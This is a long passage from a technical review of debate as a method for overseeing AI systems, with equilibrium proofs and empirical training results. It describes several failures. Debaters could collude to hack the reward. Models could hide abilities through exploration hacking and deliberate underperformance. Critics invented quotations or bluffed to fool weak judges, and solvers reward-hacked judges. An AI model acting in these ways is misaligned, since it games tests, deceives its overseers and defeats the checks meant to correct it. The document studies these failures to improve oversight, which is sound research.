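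Mistaken verdicts can also do lasting damage. Lechner and colleagues describe problems in which even the best deterministic learner makes d mistakes when every verdict is right, and any learner makes at least on the order of d × k mistakes when k verdicts are wrong. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the true answers except for k wrong ones, the number of extra mistakes can be close to k. A judge that changes its standards partway through would have a similar effect, because some of its earlier verdicts would be wrong by its later standards.

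### More than two debaters

Irving and colleagues also discuss using a new pair of agents at each step of the debate. The judge decides which member of each pair made the better statement, so each pair's payoffs add up to zero. A later agent has no reason to defend a lie told by an earlier agent on its side. But because each pair's result also depends on what earlier pairs said, the game isn't polymatrix, and the explanation for self-play's success in six-player poker doesn't carry over. Irving and colleagues also warn that a judge may find it harder to assess one statement than a whole debate.

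*Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) gives an example in which the number of debaters determines whether they tell the truth. The debaters all know which of two answers is correct. They state their answers in turn, each hearing the earlier ones, and then present evidence. If they disagree, the human picks the answer with more supporters, and the correct answer wins ties because its evidence is slightly stronger. One randomly chosen supporter of the winning answer gets a payoff of 1. Every debater also very slightly prefers the human to be wrong.

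With two debaters, both tell the truth, because a lone liar would lose the tie. With three, everyone lies:

1. Suppose the first two disagree. The third decides the result and has a 1/2 chance of the reward either way, so the slight preference tips it towards the false answer.
2. Suppose the first tells the truth. If the second lies, the third will join it, and the second has a 1/2 chance of the reward. If the second tells the truth, all three will agree and its chance is only 1/3. The second therefore lies.
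3. The first foresees that it would lose by telling the truth, so it lies too, and the others follow.

In this model, debaters all tell the truth if there is an even number of them and all lie if there is an odd number above one. The pattern reverses if the evidence for the correct answer is slightly weaker and the debaters slightly prefer the human to be right, so two debaters would then both lie. The model is too simple to use for choosing how many debaters to have, since it assumes perfect foresight and only two answers. But it shows that a tiny departure from constant-sum payoffs can change which equilibrium the debaters reach.

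### Tampering with the reward

The rules of debate can be zero-sum while the actual rewards are not. Irving and colleagues warn that a strong enough debater, Alice, could hack the debate's software so that both she and her opponent, Bob, win forever. They hope Bob would expose the attempt to win the debate, but he also wins if the hack works. Exposing Alice gives him a reward of 1 in the current debate, while going along with her gives him 1 in this debate and in every later one. Bob is therefore indifferent if he cares only about the current debate, and prefers to help Alice if he also cares about later ones.

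Repeated play makes little difference while the game remains zero-sum because, as Irving and colleagues point out, debaters gain nothing by linking one debate to the next. Once both debaters can win, they share an interest, and an equilibrium in which they tamper together may be better for both than an honest one.

In the discussion below Kovařík's post, a commenter says that training may not give the two debaters exactly opposite goals. If one learned to value a finger being on the reward button and the other learned to value there being no current in the button's wire, they could work together to unplug the button and press it against someone's finger. Debaters with opposite goals but different beliefs could also cooperate, since each might expect the same plan to work in its favour. Kovařík replies that copies of one model would mostly share beliefs. He considers tampering a problem for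 any advanced AI, and thinks that a developer who relies on one debater to block the other's tampering has already made a mistake.

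## What do the proofs about honest debate assume about training?

Debate training produces an honest model only if it brings the debaters to an equilibrium, or close to one, and debaters at that equilibrium are honest. Theorems about debate concern the second condition. They show that the best strategies are honest, given certain assumptions about the question and the judge, and they also assume that training will find those strategies.

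### When does the truth win at equilibrium?

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, study the second condition in a simple model. The world is a long list of facts that both debaters know. Each debater answers a question with a number. They then take turns revealing up to N facts each, and can't lie about them. The judge updates correctly on each fact but ignores the debaters' reasons for choosing it. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief wins. Kovařík and Carey call a debate truth-promoting if every Nash equilibrium leads to the right answer.

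Debate is truth-promoting if the answer depends on no more facts than one debater can reveal, because an honest debater can then reveal them all. With more facts, it can fail badly. Suppose the question is whether ten coins all landed heads, they all did, and each debater can reveal three facts. The honest debater reveals three heads, and the other reveals facts unrelated to the coins. The judge considers each hidden coin equally likely to be heads or tails, so the judge's probability of ten heads is 1/2⁷, or less than 1%. At equilibrium both debaters give that number as their answer, although both know that all ten coins are heads. Better training can't help, because the equilibrium answer is itself wrong.

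Kovařík and Carey suggest that if swapping the order in which the debaters argue changes the payoffs a lot, the debate is probably far from truth-promoting. But passing this test proves little, since the order makes no difference in the coin example.

### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, prove that honesty wins for a large class of questions, even when the honest debater has limited computing power. They consider questions that a person could settle by following a long procedure, some steps of which need human judgement. One of their examples is a review of whether caffeine helps students learn, which involves finding studies, discarding the flawed ones and combining the rest. In the simplest version of the debate:

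1. Alice carries out the procedure and writes down every step.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step.

If every step is right, Alice wins whatever Bob does. If her final answer is wrong, at least one step is wrong, and Bob can find it by carrying out the procedure himself. The honest debater therefore does about as much work as the procedure requires, while the judge checks only one step, however long the procedure is. This holds even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power.

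People don't always agree, so in another version Alice states the probability that a person would give a particular judgement, and Bob can challenge it. The honest side then wins at least 60% of the time, and a developer can raise this figure by repeating the debate and taking the majority result. If small errors in the probabilities have only a small effect on the result, the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the procedure. But that number can still be impractically large. Even if the result shifts by no more than the probabilities do, checking one challenged step takes about 20 million judgements with the published constants.

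Each question defines a two-player zero-sum game in which a player's payoff is its probability of winning. The theorem shows that the honest side (the one with the correct answer) has a strategy that wins with probability at least 0.6 against any opponent. The honest side must therefore win with probability at least 0.6 in every equilibrium of that game.

The honest strategy takes little compute to run, but finding it through training may take a lot. A single network also has to play well in all these games. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that two pretrained models learn to win by self-play, and their theorems don't cover whether the models succeed. Their plan also relies on Bob after training, since users trust Alice's answer unless Bob objects. If Bob has forgotten how to find errors, users would trust every answer Alice gives, including the wrong ones.

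### Flaws that nobody can find

Writing down every step is a lot of work for Alice. In recursive debate, she instead splits her claim into a few subclaims, Bob picks one to dispute, and they repeat this until the remaining claim is simple enough for the judge to check. This is much shorter, but it allows obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can find with a feasible amount of computation. Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020, after it came up in debate experiments.

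*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* illustrates obfuscation with prime numbers. Let x be the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows that x isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to find its factors. Alice claims that x is prime. She splits the numbers from 2 to √x into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor of x. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but not which one. If he guesses, Alice splits the range he picked into ten smaller ranges. After six rounds, the chance that his range still contains the factor is only one in a million.

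Bob could refute Alice if he had unlimited computing power, but among strategies that real models can run, her lie nearly always wins. Training would also teach Bob very little, because he would almost never receive a reward for objecting.

### Prover-estimator debate

In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, breaks the claim into parts, and Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each part is to be true, so he doesn't need to find the flaw. The parameter ρ ≥ 1 sets how fast the rewards grow, and k is the number of rounds remaining, starting from d.

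1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes.
2. The protocol draws yes or no at random using Bob's probability. If the draw matches Alice's answer, she earns 1/ρ^(d+1).
3. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too low, too high or about right. She then splits the claim into q subclaims.
4. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
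5. The protocol draws one combination from Bob's probabilities and works out whether it would make the claim true (1) or false (0). If Alice said "too low", she earns this value minus Bob's earlier probability, multiplied by 1/ρ^k. If she said "too high", she earns the negative of that amount. If she said "about right", she earns nothing.
6. Alice picks one subclaim, and steps 3 to 5 repeat for it.
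7. In the last round, human judgement replaces the random draw.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains, so the game is zero-sum. Alice gains in steps 5 and 7 only if she can tell in which direction Bob is wrong.

In the prime number example, Bob runs the quick test and gives "x is prime" a probability of zero, so Alice's lie earns nothing in step 2. Consistent with that estimate, he then says exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor and gives each a 10% chance. When Alice picks a range, he divides its 10% equally among the ten smaller ranges. After six rounds, he gives the current range a one in a million chance of containing a factor. If it contains none, he is off by only one in a million, so Alice can earn very little from the error.

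### The conditions and the theorems

The guarantee for an honest Alice depends on two conditions. The first, provability, requires Alice to have a strategy that correctly answers the question and every subclaim that might come up. The second, ρ-stability, requires that if Bob's probability for each subclaim is off by at most ε, the chance of getting the main claim wrong is at most ρε.

Suppose a claim is true when at least three of its four subclaims are true, and all four are. It would take at least two errors to change the result, so ρ = 2. If the claim needs all four subclaims, one error is enough, and ρ = 4. A mathematical proof in which every step is essential is therefore as unstable as possible. An earlier preprint defined stability differently, which made its main theorem wrong, and three of the paper's authors later found and fixed the error.

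The first main theorem has two parts:

- **Completeness.** If provability and stability hold, an honest Alice can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average against any Bob, however much computing power he has.
- **Soundness.** For every strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob of limited size who holds her average payoff to at most 1/ρ^(d+1) times the fraction of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error η.

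Soundness doesn't require stability. If Alice can find only unstable arguments for a true claim, the protocol rejects them, which makes the protocol less useful but not less safe.

The second theorem concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower then responds as well as possible. Alice leads here because the proof constructs Bob to fit a fixed Alice. If she answered many questions wrongly, soundness would keep her payoff below what completeness guarantees she could get by being honest, so she would gain by switching to honesty. The theorem shows that Alice answers a fraction of more than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly in every sufficiently close approximation to this equilibrium.

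"Sufficiently close" is a strict requirement. With ρ = 2, d = 5 and ε = 0.01, the guarantee of more than 95% correct answers requires that neither player can gain more than about 0.00016 by changing strategy, although the last round alone can be worth up to 1. It also requires that provability and stability each fail on at most 0.016% of questions. With four subclaims per round, the upper bound on Bob's size is about 17 trillion operations for each bit of the question, not counting a constant that the proof leaves unspecified, and each operation may consult Alice's model. A much smaller Bob might be enough.

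The proof also doesn't provide a practical way to train Bob. It builds him by gradient descent, correcting his probabilities wherever Alice could distinguish them from the true ones, and shows that a limited number of corrections is enough. But each correction uses the true answers, which take too much computation to find. The paper acknowledges that nobody can run this procedure.

### Nearly optimal and nearly honest

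"AI safety via debate", the 2018 paper that proposed the method, acknowledges that no practical system will play debate perfectly. It presents as a hope, "far from a solid argument", that debaters close to equilibrium would still try to be honest and would merely miss some arguments. It says the result will probably depend heavily on the judge, especially on how much the judge rewards finding flaws compared with making a better case.

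Suppose a lie lowers a debater's chance of winning from 50% to 45%. Lying on one question in five then lowers the debater's average chance of winning by only one percentage point. A developer who measured exploitability to the nearest percentage point could easily miss this loss, even though a fifth of the answers were false. The prover-estimator theorem has a strict limit for the same reason, since the reward for an honest answer shrinks by a factor of ρ with every extra round.

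Kovařík and Carey add that a stronger debater may win with the weaker case.

### Can gradient training reach a Stackelberg equilibrium?

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* relies on "standard methods that converge to Stackelberg equilibria in zero-sum games". It recommends updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always learns against a near-best response. At least one group has since tried to train language models with the protocol.

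A few extra updates may not be enough. In the matching pennies game from earlier, Alice chooses x to make xy small and Bob chooses y to make it large. If Bob takes five small steps for each of Alice's, they still circle the equilibrium without getting closer, at least until a probability reaches 0 or 1. If Bob moves all the way to a best response before each of Alice's steps, she ends up within one step of the equilibrium.

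Research on training a leader and a follower at different speeds has produced several guarantees, though none of them covers debate between neural networks:

- *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) proves that the latest strategies converge to a Stackelberg equilibrium when both players also feel a pull towards a reference strategy. The proof is for the tabular case, in which the program stores every probability separately. The game concerns learning from human preferences.
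- *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses a similar method with a faster follower. It points out that one language model can play both roles with different prompts, which saves memory.
- *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) guarantees only a stationary point, where the gradients give neither player a direction in which to improve. Even this requires a weak form of convexity, and the leader must learn ever more slowly relative to the follower.
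- *Finding a Multiple Follower Stackelberg Equilibrium* (2025) also reaches an approximately stationary point, under strong assumptions about the followers' game. Halving the error multiplies the bound on the number of gradient calculations by at least 64.

Debate is zero-sum, so the hardness results for general-sum games don't rule out a better guarantee. But a real debate has too many possible moves for the fast algorithms that solve small zero-sum games.

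*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests that a developer can use Alice's average payoff to tell whether training has worked, since only a mostly correct Alice can get close to 1/ρ^(d+1) at equilibrium. This check requires a strong Bob, because Alice might get as much by lying against a poorly trained one.

### The four claims of the safety case

Buhl and colleagues set out what a developer would have to show in order to rely on debate. In their example, an AI company uses an AI system for research and worries that it might sabotage the work. The system works in a data centre with no outside connection for perhaps 12 hours, sends back a research paper, and is then reset. The argument that this is safe rests on four claims:

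1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in only a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays low while the system is in use, because debate training continues.
4. With so few errors, the system can't cause an unacceptable outcome, because serious sabotage would take many bad actions.

The theorems about debate mainly support claim 2. For claim 1, Buhl and colleagues require evidence of three things. The first is that models of realistic size can play the equilibrium, which they expect a proof to show. The second is that training has reached a local equilibrium, where neither debater gains from a small change. Diminishing returns would suggest this. The third is that the local equilibrium is approximately global, so that no large change would help either.

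The last step matters because a debater can be stuck even when a much better strategy exists. Suppose Bob would win many debates with a certain kind of objection, but makes it only once in ten million replies. In a training run of a million replies, he has about a 90% chance of never making it. Training can't reinforce an objection he never makes, so his reward levels off and Alice's false answers keep winning.

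Buhl and colleagues have little evidence that ordinary training avoids this. They note that algorithms can quickly solve Stackelberg games written out as tables, but consider this weak support because debate is not such a game. Training may also be slow if a model has to turn an intuitive judgment into a very large tree of explicit arguments. They have no good evidence that training won't get stuck in a poor local optimum. They call their view that deliberate avoidance is the main danger "mostly a hunch".

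### Exploration hacking

A model might also avoid a strategy on purpose so that training can't reinforce it, which researchers call exploration hacking. For example, Bob might withhold a good objection because he doesn't want people to learn about it. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) explains why this can work. Some common training methods generate several replies to the same prompt and reinforce those that score above the group's average. If none of the replies uses the strategy, training can't reinforce it, even if it would have scored well.

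Jang and colleagues fine-tuned language models to underperform deliberately on certain biosecurity and AI research tasks. Reinforcement learning did not restore the hidden abilities, and the models still performed well on related tasks. Current frontier models sometimes reasoned explicitly about underperforming when they had enough information about their training. Because the researchers taught the fine-tuned models to resist, the experiment shows that this resistance, called exploration hacking, is possible, but not that it arises by itself.

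A model can also hold back selectively. Jang and colleagues describe a model that earns increasing reward while steering training towards the high-scoring strategies it prefers. Its reward would rise and then level off, much as in a successful run, so diminishing returns don't rule this out.

Buhl and colleagues therefore ask for "exploration guarantees", meaning evidence that the model isn't passing up substantial reward. This is easier to define than whether a model is scheming, and they have some early ideas for obtaining such evidence:

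- a second model that predicts how much reward further exploration would bring;
- the best of many replies from a trusted model, as an estimate of what the trained model should be able to find;
- analysis of the network's internal workings, to tell whether training stopped at an equilibrium or because the model failed to explore;
- experiments on models built to hold back, to show that countermeasures work.

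Their test of freezing Alice while Bob trains further could fail if Bob is still holding back.

Jang and colleagues found somewhat encouraging results on the last item in the list. They could detect their resistant models with monitors or by adding noise to the models' weights, and fine-tuning on examples of good work quickly restored the hidden abilities. Such fine-tuning may be harder to apply to debate, because a developer might not know what the missing argument looks like.

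## What has happened when language models were trained to debate?

The fullest test of debate training so far is the Google DeepMind study that Kenton and colleagues published in August 2026. It tested whether a critic can prevent reward hacking, in which a model earns more reward by exploiting scoring errors instead of doing the task better. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both Alice, the solver, and Bob, the critic. The frozen judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two thirds of the study's competition-style maths problems itself. The debating model started slightly below that level but soon passed it, so for most of the run a weaker model judged a stronger one.

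Alice's reward was r, her share of the judge's eight votes, and Bob's was 1 − r. Kenton and colleagues used the true answers only to measure Alice's accuracy. Her accuracy matters because, in their plan, a developer would keep only her first response from the debate.

They compared debate with two ways of training Alice alone:

| What set Alice's reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on new problems |
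|---|---|---|
| Judge, after reading Bob's critique | 4 | 74.7% |
| Judge, without Bob | 3 | 72.6% |
| True answers | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers. It made a larger difference after accuracy peaked. Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She learned to insert comments that imitated the judge or Bob, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained them. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob, her accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed level. This stability matters more than the two extra points at the peak, because a developer without true answers can't tell when to stop training.

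The size of the benefit is uncertain. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak is overconfident, because the calculation treats several answers to the same question as independent. They also cut the learning rate fourfold for debate to keep two-player training stable, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. Alice therefore changed more slowly than in the runs without Bob, which would delay reward hacking even if Bob's critiques were useless. Training Alice alone at the reduced rate would show how much of the stability comes from slower learning.

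Competition alone did not stop the model from exploiting the judge. In a preliminary experiment, the judge compared two of the model's solutions to the same problem and gave 1 point to the one it preferred and 0 to the other. This is also constant-sum self-play, but the model learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge scored one solution at a time.

### The critic that won almost every debate

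In early runs without a word limit, Bob won almost every debate because the judge favoured long critiques regardless of their content, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this.

Cycling, a bad equilibrium and a weak judge would each show up differently. In a cycle, Bob's long critiques would stop working once Alice found a response, and older strategies would start winning again. If training had reached a bad equilibrium when several existed, other runs under the same rules might reach a better one. If the problem is a weak judge, the bad strategy earns the most reward, so better training would only find it sooner.

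Bob's takeover fits the last description. His advantage grew without reversing, and if long critiques beat everything Alice could write, the game had no better equilibrium for her. Apart from the formatting penalty, the game was constant-sum before the word limit, so each player's payoff was the same in every equilibrium.

The same reasoning applies to accuracy. If careful and careless solutions are both equilibrium strategies for Alice in a constant-sum debate, each guarantees her the same minimum win rate whatever Bob does. The judge therefore doesn't penalize carelessness even after the best possible critique, and a different learning rule can't fix that.

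The word limit reopens the question of equilibrium selection, because Bob's penalty depends partly on the solution he has to criticise. Kenton and colleagues found no sign of a problem, since runs with different limits had similar dynamics and peak accuracy. In another experiment, they instructed Alice to give wrong answers, but training overrode the instruction and her accuracy peaked at about the usual level. This suggests that her final accuracy doesn't depend much on her initial behaviour, at least on these problems.

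The judge's weaknesses still shaped Bob's behaviour after the limit. He used bold type and capital letters, and quibbled over details such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. Early in training he often conceded that a solution was correct. Later he rarely did, even when his prompt told him to confirm correct solutions, because the reward influenced his behaviour more than the prompt did.

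Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. Bob began inventing quotations from Alice's solutions, and the judge often believed him. Giving Alice a rebuttal restored her accuracy almost to the level debate reached with the normal judge. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, a rebuttal had not helped.

They also tested whether Bob could recognise errors. They froze Alice and used the true answers to train Bob in two ways. When they rewarded him for classifying her solutions correctly, he learned to do it reasonably well, but when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from or too hard to change.

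### Did the debaters cycle?

Kenton and colleagues also ran a cross-play test on the run with a 100-word limit, because a steady win rate can hide cycling. They paired each saved version of Alice with the Bob from the same point in training and the Bobs from 5% of the run earlier and later. For about the first 40% of training, later Alices did better against the same Bob. Bob made similar progress for about the first 25%. After these early gains, neither showed a consistent trend, and Kenton and colleagues saw no clear cycles.

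This test compares only versions saved close together in training. Alice and Bob are never more than 5% of the training run apart, and two Alices who face the same Bob are at most 10% apart. If versions are saved every 5% of the run, from 0% to 100%, there are 441 ways to pair an Alice with a Bob, and the test covers 61 of them.

An invented example shows which cycles it could miss. Suppose the debaters go round a cycle like the one in the disc game, and Alice's win rate is

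50% + 10% × sin(360° × gap / length),

where "gap" is how much later in training Alice's version is than Bob's, and "length" is how much of the run one full cycle takes.

- If a cycle takes 60% of the run, Alice wins 55% of debates against a Bob from 5% earlier, which looks like steady progress. The cycle becomes visible only when the gap is above 30%. At a gap of 45%, the later Alice wins only 40%.
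- If a cycle takes 10% of the run, a gap of 5% is exactly half a cycle. Alice wins 50% and the test shows nothing.
- If a cycle takes three times as long as the run, Alice wins 51% at a gap of 5%, which is easy to lose in the noise.

A strong cycle of medium length would have looked like continued progress after the 40% mark, so the lack of a trend there is evidence against such a cycle. It is little evidence about cycles that are weak, very slow, or fast enough to fit between the saved versions.

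The test would also miss the forgetting that Irving and colleagues worried about. A Bob that had lost the ability to point out a certain kind of error would still do well against every Alice from nearby checkpoints, because none of them makes that error. To detect the loss, a developer would have to pair a Bob from the end of training with an Alice from near the beginning.

The accuracy measurements partly make up for these gaps. Alice's accuracy on new problems stayed level for the rest of the run, so any cycle that remained did little harm to her answers. A developer could not measure accuracy this way on questions without known answers.

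In an earlier experiment, reported in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained Llama 3 8B to defend assigned answers to questions about short stories. The judge could read only the passages that the debaters quoted. Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, while training a model to persuade the judge without an opponent brought no similar gain. To measure the debaters' skill, they had every model debate every other. Results for all pairs can reveal a cycle between distant versions, but the Elo ratings they calculated from those results would hide it.

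They also tried three rewards based on p, the judge's confidence in a debater's answer. Using p makes the game constant-sum, and using the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), makes it zero-sum. Using log p makes it neither, because the two debaters' total reward varies with p and is highest when the judge is undecided. The debaters trained on log-odds and on log p won 42% and 41% of their debates against the one trained on p. Breaking the constant-sum condition therefore made almost no difference to how well the debaters argued, at least over a short training run.

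### A critic that learned to bluff

In a similar experiment, which Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent work, Wells and colleagues (2026) saw a critic exploit the judge. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, an open model, working on an easier set of maths problems. The judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B in one run and the model the debaters started from in another.

Alice's accuracy rose during training, but Bob learned to condemn every solution harshly, whether it was right or wrong. In a four-turn version, he first agreed with Alice and then attacked her solution in his final turn, when she could no longer reply. The smaller judge's share of correct verdicts fell sharply after about 50 training steps, mostly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The stronger judge's share fell more slowly and by less.

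Bob's tactic kept working, so this was not cycling. The judge's weakness explains much of the tactic's success, but the rules also contributed, because Bob earned reward only when the judge rejected a solution and he always spoke last. A stronger judge delayed the tactic but did not remove his reason to use it. Wells and colleagues suggest penalising Bob when Alice can show that a critique is spurious, or having both debaters make their final statements at the same time. The results come from one random seed, so they show that this can happen but not how often it does.

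Alice improved while the judge was getting worse because the training method rewards solutions for beating the average on the same problem, not for winning outright. Suppose the judge accepts 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones. Alice loses most debates either way, but correct solutions still score better on average, so she keeps learning to write them. If the judge rejected everything, she would learn nothing. The collapse in Kenton and colleagues' runs without a word limit shows that a developer can't count on the judge to keep accepting correct solutions more often than wrong ones.

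### Does the critic need training?

Dewi Gould and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment studied judge hacking without training any model. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), they imitate the effect of training by choosing among a model's outputs:

1. For each question, they generate 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. In some experiments they add 20 rebuttals to each critique.
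2. A weaker judge gives the probability that each solution is correct after reading the critique.
3. To imitate a trained critic, they favour the critiques that lower this probability most.
4. To imitate a trained proposer, they favour the solutions that do best against that critic.

The preference has the same effect as drawing n outputs at random and keeping the best. With 50 solutions and n = 10, the highest-scoring solution is chosen 18% of the time and one of the top five 65% of the time. A formula gives these probabilities, so the researchers can adjust each player's strength separately without generating more outputs.

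This procedure involves no learning from round to round, so it can't cycle. Yet choosing solutions to coding problems by the judge's score alone raised the win rate and lowered accuracy. A weak judge is therefore enough to cause reward hacking. Adding a critic reduced the problem on coding and formal proof tasks, but choosing stronger critiques made no significant difference to accuracy on any of the three kinds of task tested.

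This seems to conflict with Kenton and colleagues' finding that debates with a frozen critic worked no better, and sometimes worse, than having no critic. They concluded that Bob has to learn alongside Alice. The results likely differ because picking the best of ten solutions to a single question does little to exploit the critic's weaknesses, whereas over a long training run Alice can learn what a frozen critic tends to miss and use it on every question. Kenton and colleagues suspect that such tricks carry over easily between questions, because a judge makes the same errors on many problems, while mathematical skills are more specific. Arcadia Alignment's method can't detect tricks that carry over in this way, and its main experiments used only 28 questions, so it doesn't settle whether training the critic helps.

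Wu et al. (2026), in *RLAC*, found that trained critics beat fixed ones, but in their setup an external validator decides whether the critic is right. The critic names one specific thing that may be wrong with a text or program, such as a test case the program might fail, and earns the point only if the validator confirms the problem. The critic doesn't have to persuade anyone, so it gains nothing by bluffing, unlike in the experiments where Bob could win by sounding confident.

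### When can a judge make use of a critic?

Three 2026 studies tested judges without training the debaters, which helps separate failures of judgement from failures of learning. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and visual logic puzzles. The stronger model in each pair proposed an answer, a second copy of it acted as critic by agreeing or disagreeing, and the weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. The study compared this with letting the proposer argue for its answer without a critic. It measured performance by macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies correct and incorrect answers.

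| Debater and judge | Task | Change when a critic joined |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) |

In the three pairs that gained, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge. Those judges also checked answers much less often once a critic was present, and tended to report the critic's opinion instead of testing it. With only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues can't separate the effects of these two conditions from each other or from general ability. But a developer could measure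 both before training, and if either is missing, a bad result could be explained without cycling.

The choice of judge can matter even when the debaters are the same. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about science and technology. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. In one set of experiments with AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to about 79%, although that drop may be due to chance. The debaters weren't learning, so equilibrium selection can't explain the difference.

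In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), 121 of 196 human judges sided with the debater who exploited a cognitive bias. Of the eight judges who based their decision on inconsistencies in the arguments, only two sided with that debater. Eight judges are too few to show that checking for inconsistencies protects a judge, but the result agrees with what Elasky and colleagues found about checking claims.

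### Prover-estimator debate with small models

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, report a different kind of failure. They trained language models on prover-estimator debate, with Alice as the prover and Bob as the estimator. Both started as copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a model with about one billion parameters, but had separate weights. The questions concerned long reading passages. Much stronger commercial models acted as the oracle, checking the final claim in each debate by majority vote.

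Training ran for up to 100 iterations. In each one, Guan and Hou ran three debates per question and updated Bob to bring its probabilities closer to the oracle's answers. They updated Alice only every fifth iteration, so at most 20 times, with a penalty for moving away from the original model.

Neither player clearly learned. Bob's accuracy hovered around 60%, and the error in his probabilities fluctuated without steadily falling. Alice's average reward stayed mostly negative, and her strategy barely changed from the original model's. Guan and Hou note that a frozen Alice would probably have done about as well. In a sample debate from a run with a three-billion-parameter model, Alice's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and Bob gave probabilities near 50% at every level.

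Guan and Hou say the players converged to degenerate strategies, and attribute this to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what gradient training can learn. Their measurements don't establish that. The prover hardly changed, so it wasn't cycling, and staying where it started doesn't show that it converged to a bad equilibrium. Its rewards were mostly negative, so it wasn't winning by persuading a weak judge either.

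Limited scale is a plausible cause of the failure, because the models struggled with the basic steps of the protocol. Models with three and eight billion parameters also failed, which Guan and Hou take as evidence that scale isn't the whole explanation. But the eight-billion-parameter run completed only 120 iterations in four days, so it tested a larger model without much more training. Guan and Hou list model size, limited computing power and shallow debates among the likely causes.

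When Alice's subclaims drifted from the original question, the oracle's verdict on the last one was weak evidence of whether her answer was right. Guan and Hou found that the resulting rewards were noisy and only weakly related to correctness. Their game also differed from the one in the theory, where Bob loses exactly what Alice gains. Bob instead learned from the oracle's labels, while Alice's reward also encouraged correct final answers. The zero-sum guarantee therefore wouldn't automatically apply even if both players had learned well.

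Guan and Hou propose experiments that could separate these causes. A researcher would first check that the oracle gives consistent verdicts on simple claims, and then train Bob alone on a fixed set of well-formed subclaims. If Bob still couldn't give accurate probabilities without an opponent, the cause would be the model, the labels or the training method. If he could, but lost the ability once Alice started learning too, the cause would more likely be the interaction between the two players.

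## If one model plays both attacker and defender, what does a safe equilibrium prove?

Automated red-teaming has a much simpler safety theorem than debate. It comes from Self-RedTeam (Liu et al., 2025; later version at ICML 2026), which trains one language model as both attacker and defender. The theorem is that a defender at a Nash equilibrium answers every prompt safely.

### The proof and its assumptions

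In the theorem's game, a reward model gives the defender −1 for an unsafe reply and between 0 and 1 for a safe one, and the attacker gets the negative of the defender's reward. A plain refusal always earns the defender 0.

1. Suppose the players are at an equilibrium, but the defender gives an unsafe reply to some prompt.
2. An attacker who always sent that prompt would hold the defender to −1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the defender earns −1 at equilibrium.
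3. The defender could earn 0 by refusing everything. It would gain by switching, so the players were not at an equilibrium after all.

The theorem doesn't rule out harmful replies that the reward model misses. It also assumes that training reaches an equilibrium, which Liu and colleagues don't prove. In the talk *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*, Jaques (2025), one of the method's senior authors, describes the game as "at least pointing us in the right direction".

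The proof assumes the defender always gives the same reply to the same prompt, but language models usually sample their replies at random. With random replies, the proof shows only that the defender's average reward on each prompt is at least 0. If a helpful, safe reply to some prompt earns 0.5 and an unsafe one earns −1, an equilibrium defender could still answer that prompt unsafely a third of the time, because 2/3 × 0.5 − 1/3 = 0. This can't happen on malicious prompts, meaning those for which no safe reply earns more than a refusal.

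An approximate equilibrium also gives some protection against malicious prompts. If exploitability is 0.01, the defender answers any malicious prompt unsafely at most 1% of the time. An attacker who can send the same prompt 100 times might still have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Always refusing is also an equilibrium

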